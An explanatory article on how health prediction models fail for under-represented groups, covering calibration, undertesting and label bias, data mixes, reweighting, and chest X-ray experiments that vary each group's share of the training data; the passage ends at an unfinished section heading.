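# Health prediction models trained on data that under-represents marginalized groups: how they fail and how the harm is detected in use

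## How health prediction models are built, and who is missing from their data

A health prediction model is a formula or computer program that turns facts about a person, such as age, blood pressure and recent laboratory results, into a risk score, which is the estimated chance of some outcome. Hospitals and health agencies use risk scores to decide who gets a scan, a call from a care manager or an urgent visit from a doctor. The simplest models are checklists that a doctor can add up by hand. Newer ones take in dozens of measurements and update the score throughout the day. Most models are built from the records of earlier patients, called training data, which show facts about those patients and what happened to them.

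A health prediction model can learn only the patterns in its training records. A group is under-represented when its records are too few, too poor in quality or too inaccurate about outcomes for the model to serve its members well. This matters most for marginalized groups, meaning people with less access to care or less influence. These groups vary by setting and include women in a health system set up for male veterans, lower castes in parts of South Asia and rural patients in much of Africa. Research has not covered these groups evenly. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI and found that 90% defined groups by demographic traits such as sex, race or age, and only 19% by socioeconomic ones such as income or insurance.

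### From old records to an alert on a ward

CHARTwatch is an early-warning system designed to spot patients who are about to get much worse. It is used on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, a 78-bed ward with about 4,000 admissions a year. In *From compute to care*, Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it.

They started with the ward's completed admissions from April 2011 to December 2019, and took each patient's age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results. They divided each stay into six-hour windows and averaged repeated measurements within a window. Hospital records contain errors (the highest body temperature in the training data was 6,932 °C), so they trimmed extreme values. They replaced a missing measurement with the previous one, or with the average if there was no earlier one. They also included as model inputs whether staff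 had taken each measurement in that window and how long ago the previous one was.

Next they needed a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. For CHARTwatch this was death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care, to a small unit for sicker patients, or to palliative care. Staff decide on the transfers, so they are a proxy label, a stand-in for what doctors want to know, which is whether the patient's body is failing. If staff were slower to send some patients to intensive care, the records would understate those patients' deterioration.

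The finished model gives each patient a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which staff act. Clinicians told the team that they would accept about two false alerts for every true one. The team therefore set the high-risk threshold at a level where they expected 40% of flagged patients to deteriorate. In use, about 27% did.

A program now recalculates the scores every hour. When a patient's score crosses the threshold, the ward doctors and the charge nurse get an alert on their phones, and staff are supposed to check the patient's vital signs every four hours. The system sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day, for about 84 patients. Staff kept to the schedule after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% about a year later. Patients can therefore be disadvantaged at any stage: they may be missing from the old records, have few measurements in them, be sick but never transferred,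 score just below the threshold, or trigger an alert without then being checked.

### Four measures, and a gap that the average hides

A hypothetical model predicts which patients on a hospital ward will deteriorate. It is used for two groups of 1,000 patients each, and 100 patients in each group deteriorate. The model flags 80 of those 100 in group A and 60 in group B. It also raises 180 false alarms in group A and 90 in group B.

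| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged in time | 80 | 60 |
| Missed | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms among the other 900 | 180 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% |
| Share of all 1,000 sorted correctly | 80% | 87% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. Sensitivity across both groups combined is 70%, which would look respectable in a hospital report. For comparison, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested a ward score that the US Food and Drug Administration later cleared. On its scale of 0 to 100, sensitivity was 51.8% at a threshold of 93 and 38.6% at 97.

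Yet the model in the example misses twice as many people in group B. If group B made up only a tenth of the patients, overall sensitivity would rise to 78% and the problem would be even harder to see. The accuracy figures in the bottom row of the table are misleading because they are higher for group B, which the model fails more often. Most patients are well, so accuracy mostly reflects how often the model correctly identifies people who are not ill.

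A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed risks, so about 10% of people given a 10% risk should have the outcome. Suppose scores average 10% in group A and 7% in group B. Among 1,000 people in B, the model predicts that 70 will deteriorate, but 100 do. Because the scores in B are too low, fewer people there cross the common threshold, whether they are sick or well. That would explain why B has more misses and fewer false alarms.

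The AUC (area under the curve), the measure that researchers report most prominently, may not reveal this at all. It is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the AUC could be identical in A and B, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and scores that are all too low can still be in the right order. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In their test data its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. If all its estimates were divided by 100, no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery, but the AUC would not change. They conclude that no AUC value, however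 high, shows that a model is useful.

The fix depends on which problem the model has. If group B's scores are in the right order but too low, raising them will identify many of the missed patients. Raising them won't help if the model ranks patients within group B badly, and the cause is then probably in the data.

### Too few records, poorer records, wrong labels

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) has separate questions for three faults that people often group together as "biased data". These faults have different causes and need different remedies.

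**Too few records.** Wang and colleagues cite a melanoma detector that matched a dermatologist's accuracy but had learned mostly from images of light skin, and so would probably do worse on dark skin. Still, scarcity does not settle the matter alone. Among the 901,491 admissions in the training data for eCARTv5 were only 666 by Pacific Islander or Native Hawaiian patients and 1,445 by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. When Churpek and colleagues tested the score at other hospitals, its AUC was highest for the first of these groups (0.862) and lowest for the second (0.814). A plausible reading is that fast breathing and falling blood pressure mean much the same in most bodies, so that a model can borrow what it learned from everyone else. Skin images offer less to borrow. (These are AUCs, so they leave open whether the scores run too high or too low.)

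Even when a group has many records, those records can be less complete or less accurate than those of other groups. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that differences in skin characteristics have led to systematic racial bias in readings from pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen. Records are also less complete when a group gets fewer tests. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor, matching visits by age, sex, main complaint and urgency score. In Boston, 63.0% of White patients and 61.3% of Black patients got a complete blood count, and 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients got a blood culture, which looks for bacteria in the blood. Before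 matching, the gap in blood counts was 9.1 percentage points. A larger share of Black patients (19.3%) than White patients (17.2%) got a test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. Results in Ann Arbor were similar.

These gaps are small, and the study could not determine why doctors ordered the tests or which testing rate was right. It does show that patients who seem similar when they arrive can end up with different data in their records, and that the group tested more often varies by test.

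The label, meaning the recorded outcome a model learns to predict, can itself be wrong. A well-known example is the use of health-care cost as a label for health need. A problem that is probably more common is that many outcomes are recorded only if someone ordered a test, and developers often count untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) analysed the consequences in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. For example, if 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000 have an infection, and doctors test 90 of the infected people in one group but only 60 in the other, the records will show risks of 9% and 6%. A model trained on those records may score the second group too low. If it does, doctors who trust the scores will test that group even less, and the next round of training data will be less accurate.

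Adding more records like these would not fix the problem, because they would reinforce the same error. An ordinary check of the model would not expose the error either, since it would compare the predictions with the same faulty labels. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* therefore recommends asking how a diagnosis came to appear in the data, including who was tested, who was referred and which groups were more likely to be missing.

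Unequal testing does not always make a model perform worse for one group than for another. Chang and colleagues show that if two groups have the same mix of characteristics, and those characteristics carry the same risk in both, the model will rank patients equally well in each group, however unevenly doctors tested them. The model cannot tell the groups apart, so any harm affects both equally. Chang and colleagues also expected no gap where the skipped tests would all have been negative. A gap arises when the skipped tests would have found real cases and the groups differ in their characteristics or in how the disease presents, as heart attacks can between women and men. In practice, groups usually do differ in one of these ways.

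One missing test can cause two of these faults at once. If an infected patient never had a blood culture, a model that uses the result as an input has less information about that patient, and a model that predicts infection has the patient wrongly labeled as healthy in its training data.

### Missed benefit and widened gaps

An equity harm here means either a benefit that a group misses or a gap between groups that grows because of how a model works or how people use it. A gap can grow even when both groups benefit. In the earlier example of groups A and B, suppose nurses caught 50 of the 100 deteriorating patients in each group before the model was introduced. With the model, they catch 80 in group A and 60 in group B, which creates a gap of 20 patients.

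Suppose instead that the nurses had been catching 60 patients in A and 40 in B. The model raises those numbers to 80 and 60, so the gap stays the same. Group B still misses a benefit, because a model that worked as well for B as for A would have caught 20 more of B's patients. Telling these situations apart requires a record of care before the model, which a test of the model's accuracy cannot provide.

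The way people respond to a score can also widen a gap. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants. Adding an estimate of the risk of reoffending lowered the chance of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for poorer ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. A ward alert would do similar harm if nurses responded to it faster for some patients than for others, even if its scores were equally good for everyone.

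### How people drop out of the data

Under-representation begins at recruitment. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined the 690 clinical decision instruments on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators that doctors use widely. Most are short scores rather than machine-learning systems. They had a median of five inputs and were based on a median of 853 patients, though one was based on only five. Participants were 73% White and 55% male. Of the 374 instruments compared by sex, 242 (65%) had more male than female participants. Latino people made up a smaller share of participants than of the US population.

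The review judged where the instruments came from by their authors' institutions, of which 52% were in North America and 31% in Europe. This is a rough guide to where the patients lived, but doctors use these tools far from where they were developed. The Kruis Score for irritable bowel syndrome was developed in a group with more women than men, which fits the pattern of the disease in Western countries, but in Asia the condition is about equally common in both sexes.

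Other people drop out after joining. For 177 of the instruments (26%), researchers could establish the outcome only by following patients over time. For 70 of those (10% of all the instruments), at least part of the follow-up required phone calls or in-person visits. These are harder to complete for people without transport, a steady phone number or fluency in the researchers' language. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a scan after a minor head injury, left out patients they could not reach.

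Obra and colleagues call all this *potential* bias. They compared the make-up of the studies with the general US population, not with the people who have each disease, and they did not test whether any instrument works worse for any group. The review shows how common the conditions for harm are, but not how often harm follows.

The least visible losses happen when researchers clean the data. A routine step such as excluding patients with missing laboratory values can change the racial and ethnic makeup of a dataset. In *Equiflow*, Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) present a software tool that tracks who remains after each filter, and try it on a database of intensive-care patients from more than 200 US hospitals. Restricting the data to patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and no known heart disease left 17,161 people, 78.0% of them White. Requiring a troponin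 result cut that to 1,094, 85.3% of them White. About 7% of White patients passed this last filter, compared with under 2% of Hispanic patients (11 of 666).

The filter also left an older and sicker group, as one would expect if doctors order troponin tests when they suspect a heart problem. Some of the shift may come from differences between hospitals in who gets the test or whether the result reaches the database. Nobody trained a model, so the exercise measures only the change in who is in the data, not any effect on a model's predictions.

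Not every filter changes the mix of patients this much. In a second database, Ellen and colleagues began with 65,366 patients, one intensive-care stay each, and excluded those who stayed less than 12 hours or had no result for creatinine, a routine measure of kidney function. This removed only 4,006 people and barely changed the mix of ages, sexes and insurance types, probably because intensive-care staff measure creatinine in almost everyone, whereas a doctor has to think of ordering a troponin test.

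## What statistical theory predicts for a group with little data

To fit a prediction model, developers first choose a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from what actually happened. A computer then searches for the settings that give the lowest average loss over the training data. Nobody has to mention groups at any point, but they affect the result all the same. As Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) set out in *Representation Matters*, the average equals each group's own loss multiplied by that group's share, all added up. For a group A with 95% of the records and a group B with 5%:

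average loss = 0.95 × (loss in A) + 0.05 × (loss in B)

Cutting A's loss by 0.01 lowers the average loss as much as cutting B's by 0.19. A change that lowers A's loss by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.18 therefore lowers the average, and training will make that change.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers a very simple case. A model must give everyone the same number, but the right number is −1 for one group and 1 for the other. If the groups make up 95% and 5% of the data and the loss is the squared error, the best single answer is −0.9. The large group's loss is then 0.01 and the small group's is 3.61. An answer of 0 would give both groups the same loss, but it would raise the average loss from 0.19 to 1. If the loss is the absolute error instead, the best answer is exactly −1, even if the split is 51 to 49.

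Lowering one group's loss raises the other's here only because the model uses a single number for both. When one formula is right for everyone, changes that lower A's loss also lower B's, and each group's share of the training data matters much less.

### One slope for two groups

Real models are more flexible than a single number, but they compromise in the same way wherever they treat two groups as alike. Suppose that a blood marker predicts an illness, and that the average risk is 10% in both groups. In group A, with 95% of the records, risk rises by 2 percentage points for each unit of the marker. In group B it rises by only 0.5 points. The marker has the same average and the same spread in both. A model that fits one straight line to everyone will settle on the weighted average of the slopes:

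0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.925

The model's slope is wrong by 0.075 percentage points per unit for A and by 1.425 for B. A member of B whose marker is two units above average has a true risk of 11%, but the model predicts 13.85%. For a member two units below average, the true risk is 9% and the model predicts 6.15%.

Two common checks would miss this. B's predictions are right on average because the errors at the two ends cancel out, and the AUC within B does not fall because the scores are in the right order. (With several markers, each with its own wrong slope, the order would usually be less accurate too.) If B's slope were the steeper one, the members of B at highest risk would get scores that are too low.

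A million more records in the same proportions would leave the shared slope at 1.925. Equal numbers from each group would move it to 1.25, which is wrong by 0.75 for both. B needs its own slope, which the model can learn only from B's records. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 10% risk, and a marker whose standard deviation is one unit, the typical random error in a slope learned from n records is about 30/√n percentage points. That is 3 points with 100 records, 1.3 with 500 and 0.4 with 5,000. Below about 440 records, B's own slope would typically be further from the truth than the shared one, so a group with few records may have no reliable slope to use.

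A pooled model that ignores group membership assumes equal slopes, equal baseline risk (people with identical measurements are equally likely to fall ill regardless of group), and that a missing value means the same thing for everyone. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found a case where all three assumptions look doubtful. They predicted colorectal cancer over ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A known family history of the disease was associated with 1.74 times the odds of getting it among White participants, but 0.98 times the odds among Black participants, for whom it predicted nothing. A model that left out race estimated the odds ratio at 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants.

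Baseline risk also differed. Among people with no known family history, the odds of cancer were 1.38 times as high for Black participants as for White participants. The model treated "don't know" as "no family history", and 7.2% of Black participants gave that answer, compared with 4.4% of White participants. Black participants also reported a known family history less often, despite having more cancer, so Zink and colleagues think that family history records were less reliable for them. Adding race to the model raised the proportion of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The AUC for Black participants barely changed (0.608 to 0.611).

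Black participants made up 69% of this cohort, so the problem looks like poorer records rather than too few. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race to a model does not always help and can make disparities worse, for instance when the label is biased.

### How much more records help

Rolf and colleagues express the effect of headcount in one formula, a scaling law for the loss in a group g:

R_g = σ²n_g^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ

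Here n_g is the number of records from the group and n is the number from everyone. The first term is the loss that only the group's own records can reduce, such as error in estimating a slope specific to that group. Its size depends on σ², and p sets how fast it shrinks as n_g grows. The second term is the loss that anyone's records can reduce, and τ² and q play the same roles in it. The last term, δ, is the loss that remains however much data there is.

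If developers train a separate model for each group, τ² is zero because each model uses only its own group's records. If group membership is irrelevant to the outcome and the model reflects that, σ² is zero and records from any group are equally useful. Many cases lie in between, such as two groups that share their slopes but differ in baseline risk. Rolf and colleagues show that the model then needs a group's own records only to estimate that group's baseline, while records from both groups help estimate the slopes.

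As an illustration, set σ² and τ² to 1, p and q to 0.5, and δ to 0.10.

| | Records from A | Records from B | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9,500 | 500 | 0.120 | 0.155 |
| 500 more from A | 10,000 | 500 | 0.120 | 0.154 |
| 500 more from B | 9,500 | 1,000 | 0.120 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 in the mix with the lowest average loss | 8,770 | 1,230 | 0.121 | 0.139 |

At the start, 0.045 of B's loss comes from its own shortage of records, 0.010 from the shared term and 0.100 from the floor. Adding 500 records from A barely reduces either group's loss, while adding 500 from B cuts B's loss by 0.013. Returns diminish quickly, because with these values halving the 0.045 takes four times as many records from B.

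Rolf and colleagues prove that under their law, if groups differ only in size, the mix of records that minimizes average loss gives small groups more than their share of the population. B makes up 5% of the population, but with the values above it should get about 12% of the records (last row of the table). Compared with giving B 5% of the records, this lowers average loss only from 0.1220 to 0.1216, but it lowers B's own loss by 0.016. Under this model, at least, aiming for overall accuracy does not justify under-representing a small group.

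Rolf and colleagues tested the law on five datasets. The only medical one contained photographs of skin lesions, which a model had to classify as benign or malignant. They kept the number of training images fixed and varied the share from patients aged 55 or over. Across the middle of the range, the average loss stayed fairly flat while the loss for each age group changed much more. The average rose sharply once older patients made up less than about a fifth of the data. The fitted law suggested that images of younger patients did little to reduce the loss for older patients, while images of either group reduced it for younger patients.

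The exponent p was 0.20 for older patients and 0.13 for younger ones, far below the 0.5 used in the illustration. Doubling a group's records cuts the first term by 29% when p is 0.5 but by only 13% when p is 0.20, so the table above is probably optimistic for problems of this kind. For the datasets of book reviews, online students and census incomes, the total number of records mattered more than the number from the group.

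These estimates are unreliable. In one test, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews in two genres to plan a larger collection. Their plan gave the lowest loss of the three they compared for the genre with the higher loss, without raising the average loss. But across ten pilot samples, the share of a 40,000-review collection that their method recommended for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

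The law also assumes that extra records never make a model worse. One of the studies that provided the skin images supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. When Rolf and colleagues left that study out, the AUC on patients from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

In some of the experiments that Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) report in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, a group's share of the training data made no difference, so they could not get stable estimates from the law for some groups. They offer a partial explanation for models that first turn an image or a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then predict from that list. Their explanation uses a quantity ε, which is the largest difference between the groups, among people with the same outcome, in how often their representations fall in any given region. If developers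 retrain only the final prediction step on a different mix of groups, a group's accuracy can change by at most 2ε plus any change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.01, 2ε is two percentage points. This fits the earlier suggestion about ward scores, that a model can learn from other patients' data when illness looks much the same in everyone.

### What a shortage means for one patient

Loss is an average over many people. For a single patient, a shortage of similar records widens the margin of error around the risk score. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, show how to estimate that margin before building the model. The variance of a patient's predicted risk depends on the patient's characteristics and how common they are in the data, and it is inversely proportional to the total number of records. Halving the margin therefore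 takes four times as many records.

One of their examples is a model for acute kidney injury. An older rule, which aims for reliable predictions across the population as a whole, called for at least 511 participants. With 795, the expected 95% interval around a patient's risk was on average 13 percentage points wide for White patients, 24 for Black, 29 for Hispanic and 35 for Asian patients. The average chance of ending up on the wrong side of the decision threshold was 10% for White patients and 19% for Asian patients. (Scarcity need not be the only cause, since intervals also tend to be wider for patients whose risk is closer to 50%.)

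*Effective sample size* (2023), from Leiden University Medical Center, expresses a prediction's uncertainty more intuitively, as the number of similar patients whose average outcome would be equally uncertain. For a patient with a 17% risk, an interval 13 percentage points wide corresponds to roughly 130 similar patients, and one 35 points wide to about 18. A doctor who sees the same score for two patients can't tell from it that one prediction is based on much less data.

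Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) note in a companion paper that current sample-size guidance for outcomes measured on a continuous scale still does not explicitly address the precision of predictions.

### Which remedy fits which fault

More data from a group is often the right remedy, but not always. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. The difference in error between two groups is then the sum of the differences in each part.

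| Part of the error | What it is | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | How much the predictions depend on which records happened to be in the training data | More records from the group |
| Bias | Error that remains, even with unlimited records, because the model's form does not fit the group | A richer model, for example with a separate slope |
| Noise | Variation in outcomes that the recorded facts cannot predict | New or better measurements |

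"Bias" here has its narrow statistical meaning. In the earlier example, the error of 1.425 is bias, and the error of 30/√n comes from variance. A richer model reduces bias but increases variance, so it can make predictions worse for a small group. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that using separate models for each group made errors more common in both groups, because each model had fewer records to learn from.

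If noise differs between groups, even the best possible model will be more accurate for one group than for another. Developers can then close the gap only by measuring additional variables or by making the model less accurate than it could be for at least one group. Chen and colleagues consider the second option hard to defend in medicine.

One test of the method used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, and increasing the training records from 1,000 to 10,000 shrank that gap by 40%. The extrapolated gap with unlimited records was still about 4 percentage points. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, compared with 54% and 46% in other jobs. One possible reason for the wider gap among managers is that the recorded information explains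 men's pay better than women's. If so, more detailed job categories would help more than records from more people.

One study used the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston to predict death in hospital. The model had the lowest error rate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for White patients. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), yet the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. Among patients with cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Adding records narrowed some of the gaps, but ranking the groups by size would not have shown which one the model served worst.

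All of this assumes that the labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues explicitly set faulty labels aside. Where undertesting has distorted the labels, adding records reduces the variance of the model's estimates but does not correct their bias.

### Why reweighting helps less than better data

Collecting records is expensive, so developers often try to give the small group's existing records more influence in training. One way is to multiply the loss on each of these records by a weight. In the two-slope example, a weight of 19 makes B's 5% count as much as A's 95%. The shared slope moves from 1.925 to 1.25. B's error per unit falls from 1.425 to 0.75, and A's rises from 0.075 to 0.75. Another method, worst-group training, minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. In this example it arrives at the same slope of 1.25. Both methods change how the error is divided between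 the groups, but the model still fits a single line to both.

Weighting also does not add information. Five hundred people counted 19 times are still 500 people, and any chance oddity among them also counts 19 times. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the weights happen to match how variable the loss is in each group, a different mix of records would give an estimate of the same target with less random error.

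Giving a group more weight in training also has little effect when a very large model fits its training data perfectly, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. One task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. They compared an ordinary model with a worst-group model, which is trained to minimize the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. When both models were trained until they fitted all the training data, each scored 41.1% on its worst group. When training was stopped early, the worst-group model scored 88.3% on its worst group and the ordinary model 25.0%, but the worst-group model's average accuracy was lower, at 91.8% compared with 94.6%.

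That is a large gain, but the task suited worst-group training. Most blond people in the photographs were women, so an ordinary model could use gender as a shortcut, which worst-group training penalized. Even with this training, scarce data still limited how well the model handled new images. In a similar task with photographs of birds, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test images for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest.

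*Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) derives a related trade-off for models with far more parameters than records, in which weights that reduce the worst group's error increase the majority's. In the experiments by Rolf and colleagues, weighting and worst-group training helped most when a group was almost absent from the data. They helped less than a well-chosen mix of records did, and their benefit shrank as the mix improved. For book ratings, weighting increased the loss.

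Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the most relevant test for health care in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. They predicted death, long stays and readmission from the records of 212,140 Stanford hospital patients, and death alone from two intensive-care databases. They defined groups by age, sex, and race and ethnicity, and compared ordinary training on everyone against balanced sampling, separate models for each group, and several kinds of worst-group training.

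With few exceptions, no method beat ordinary training. Balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients in the Stanford model of hospital deaths, and separate models improved it for patients under 45. For readmission, no method improved on ordinary training. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a particular group further may require more records from it, or extra measurements that make its outcomes easier to predict.

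The datasets were large, however, and even the smallest racial or ethnic group analysed at Stanford had 8,189 patients. The researchers acknowledge that the alternatives might do better with small datasets or extreme imbalance. Some of their group estimates were also too imprecise to rule out modest benefits. The result is therefore a good reason to expect little from reweighting in a big hospital system, but a weaker reason to expect little in a clinic with 40 patients from the group.

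### When badly served people leave

The results so far assume fixed training data. Hashimoto and colleagues study a service that keeps retraining its model on its current users, while people who get bad predictions stop using it. They calculate a group's number of users in the next round by multiplying its current number by the fraction who stay, then adding new arrivals. The fraction who stay falls as the model's loss on that group rises.

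Suppose that 1,000 new people from each of two groups arrive every round, and that the share of each group's users who leave each round equals the model's error rate for that group. A group with a 10% error rate will settle at 10,000 users, and one with a 20% error rate at 5,000. The next model is then trained on twice as many people from the first group as from the second, so it becomes more accurate for the first group and less accurate for the second. If the error rates become 8% and 30%, the groups will move towards 12,500 and 3,333 users.

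A gap in accuracy can develop even between groups that start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size, with a model that at first served both well. This fair starting point was unstable. Small random differences in accuracy made one group shrink slightly, the model adjusted to the other, and on most runs accuracy for the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Whether a system is this unstable depends on how much improving the model for one group worsens it for the other, and on how readily people leave. Without that trade-off between groups, the spiral doesn't occur.

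A form of worst-case training that gives extra weight to the people with the highest losses, without using information about their group, kept accuracy at about 80% in the simulation. Hashimoto and colleagues also tried it on real users of a program that suggests the next word in a tweet. Among people assigned to type tweets in African-American English, the share who said they were willing to keep using the program rose from 0.7 to 0.85. They were surveyed after a single session, and the long-run effects were calculated by putting such answers into the equations.

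No one in this work studied patients, and the analogy with health care is loose because a patient on a ward cannot opt out of an early-warning score. The data could shrink in other ways, for example if people stop coming to a clinic that has failed them, or if doctors trust a low score and order fewer tests, as in the loop that Chang and colleagues describe. Either change would affect the model only if someone retrained it on the newer records. The proposed remedy also suits medicine poorly. Hashimoto and colleagues call it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be the group that has suffered discrimination. Some may have high losses only because their outcomes were recorded wrongly.

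## Experiments that change who is in the training data

Researchers can study the effect of under-representation by deliberately varying one group's share of the training data. They draw several training sets of the same size from a large collection of patient records, with the group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. They train a model on each set and test it on held-out patients, separately for each group. Keeping the sets the same size ensures that no model has the advantage of more data overall. But each record added from one group replaces a record from another, so the experiment measures how much more a group benefits from its own records than from other groups' records.

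Careful experimenters also keep the proportion of sick people constant. Heart disease is more common in older people, so a training set with more of them would otherwise contain more cases to learn from, and the model might improve for that reason alone.

### Where more records from a group helped it

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The team used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which a program had labelled with 14 diseases using radiologists' reports. Women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. Men and women had the same number of images of each disease, and the team repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

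Models trained only on men had a lower AUC for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. The pattern was the same in the Stanford collection CheXpert and with two other neural network designs. When a sex made up 25% of the training images, its average AUC was significantly lower than when it made up 50%. Increasing its share from 50% to 100% brought no significant gain, which fits the diminishing returns in the scaling law. A balanced training set therefore did not measurably lower the AUC for either sex.

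A later study, *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (Meissen, Breuer and colleagues, 2024), found a more nearly linear relationship between a group's share of the training data and the model's performance on that group. It tested models that are trained only on X-rays of healthy people and then give each new image an anomaly score, which is higher the more the image differs from the training images. Such a model could pick out images for a radiologist to read first. The researchers trained 1,560 models on the NIH and Stanford collections and on MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital. They varied the shares of men and women, of young (up to 31) and old (61 and over) patients, and, in the Boston data only, of Black and White patients.

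Model performance for a group rose almost linearly with the group's share of the training data. The correlation between the two was 0.979 for sex, 0.971 for age and 0.682 for race, and it was weakest for White patients (0.398). Meissen and colleagues could train models at 0% and 100%, draw a line between the two results, and predict performance at any share in between with an average error of about 0.006. The correlations measure how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Over the full range, performance changed by 0.089 for women and 0.050 for men, so raising women's share from 10% to 50% would improve performance for them by about 0.036.

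These figures come from a modified AUC that combines, at each threshold, the sensitivity for all patients with the false alarms in one group. When Meissen and colleagues calculated an ordinary AUC within each group on the NIH images, the benefit of a larger share of the training data disappeared. Healthy members of a group that was scarce in the training data received higher anomaly scores, and so more false alarms at a threshold shared with everyone else. The ordinary AUC doesn't show this because it depends only on the order of scores within the group.

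### Equal shares, unequal results

In the same experiments, balancing the training set often did not equalize performance, so scarcity was not the whole problem. With equal numbers of men and women from the NIH collection, the anomaly detector scored 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Performance was closest to equal when women made up 70% of the training images at Stanford and 80% in Boston. For the NIH images, it was closest to equal when the training set contained no men, partly because the model became worse for men. Performance did not differ significantly between Black and White patients when their shares of the training data were equal.

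One proposed explanation is anatomical. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes how the shadow of the breast on an X-ray can hide a cloudy patch in the lung or confuse the person reading the image, so even radiologists find the base of the lungs harder to examine in women. If this also explained the models' errors, adding more images of women would only partly reduce them.

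Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias ...?*, tested this idea on the NIH and Stanford images. They trained separate models for each disease on sets of images in which 0%, 50% or 100% came from women. The share of women made a large difference for some diseases, but in most cases it did not determine which sex the model served better. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), models trained on NIH images did better for men even when every training image came from a woman. Models trained and tested on Stanford images did better for women whatever the share of women in the training data.

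A performance gap caused by a fixed difference between male and female bodies should not change direction between two hospitals. Weng and colleagues cut off the lower two-fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, and the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps between men and women appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, whichever collection the model was trained on. For this disease, at least, much of the gap seems to come from the images or labels used for testing.

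Weng and colleagues name label errors, differences in image quality, and other differences between the male and female patients as possible causes, without singling one out. They found signs of label errors. The usual labelling programs can mistake a radiologist's note of "no change from previous" for a healthy result, and some patients in the NIH collection have as many as 184 images. Weng and colleagues therefore kept one image per patient and, where they could, chose one labelled as diseased. Performance was consistently better than with a randomly chosen image, especially for the NIH collection, which they take as a sign that many sick patients carry a "no finding" label. Choosing images this way may also make the task easier, because the healthy examples then come only from people who never had the disease label. If label errors are more common for one sex, the test will show a gap that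 no mix of training images can remove. Weng and colleagues could not establish whether this was the cause.

### Where a group's share hardly matters

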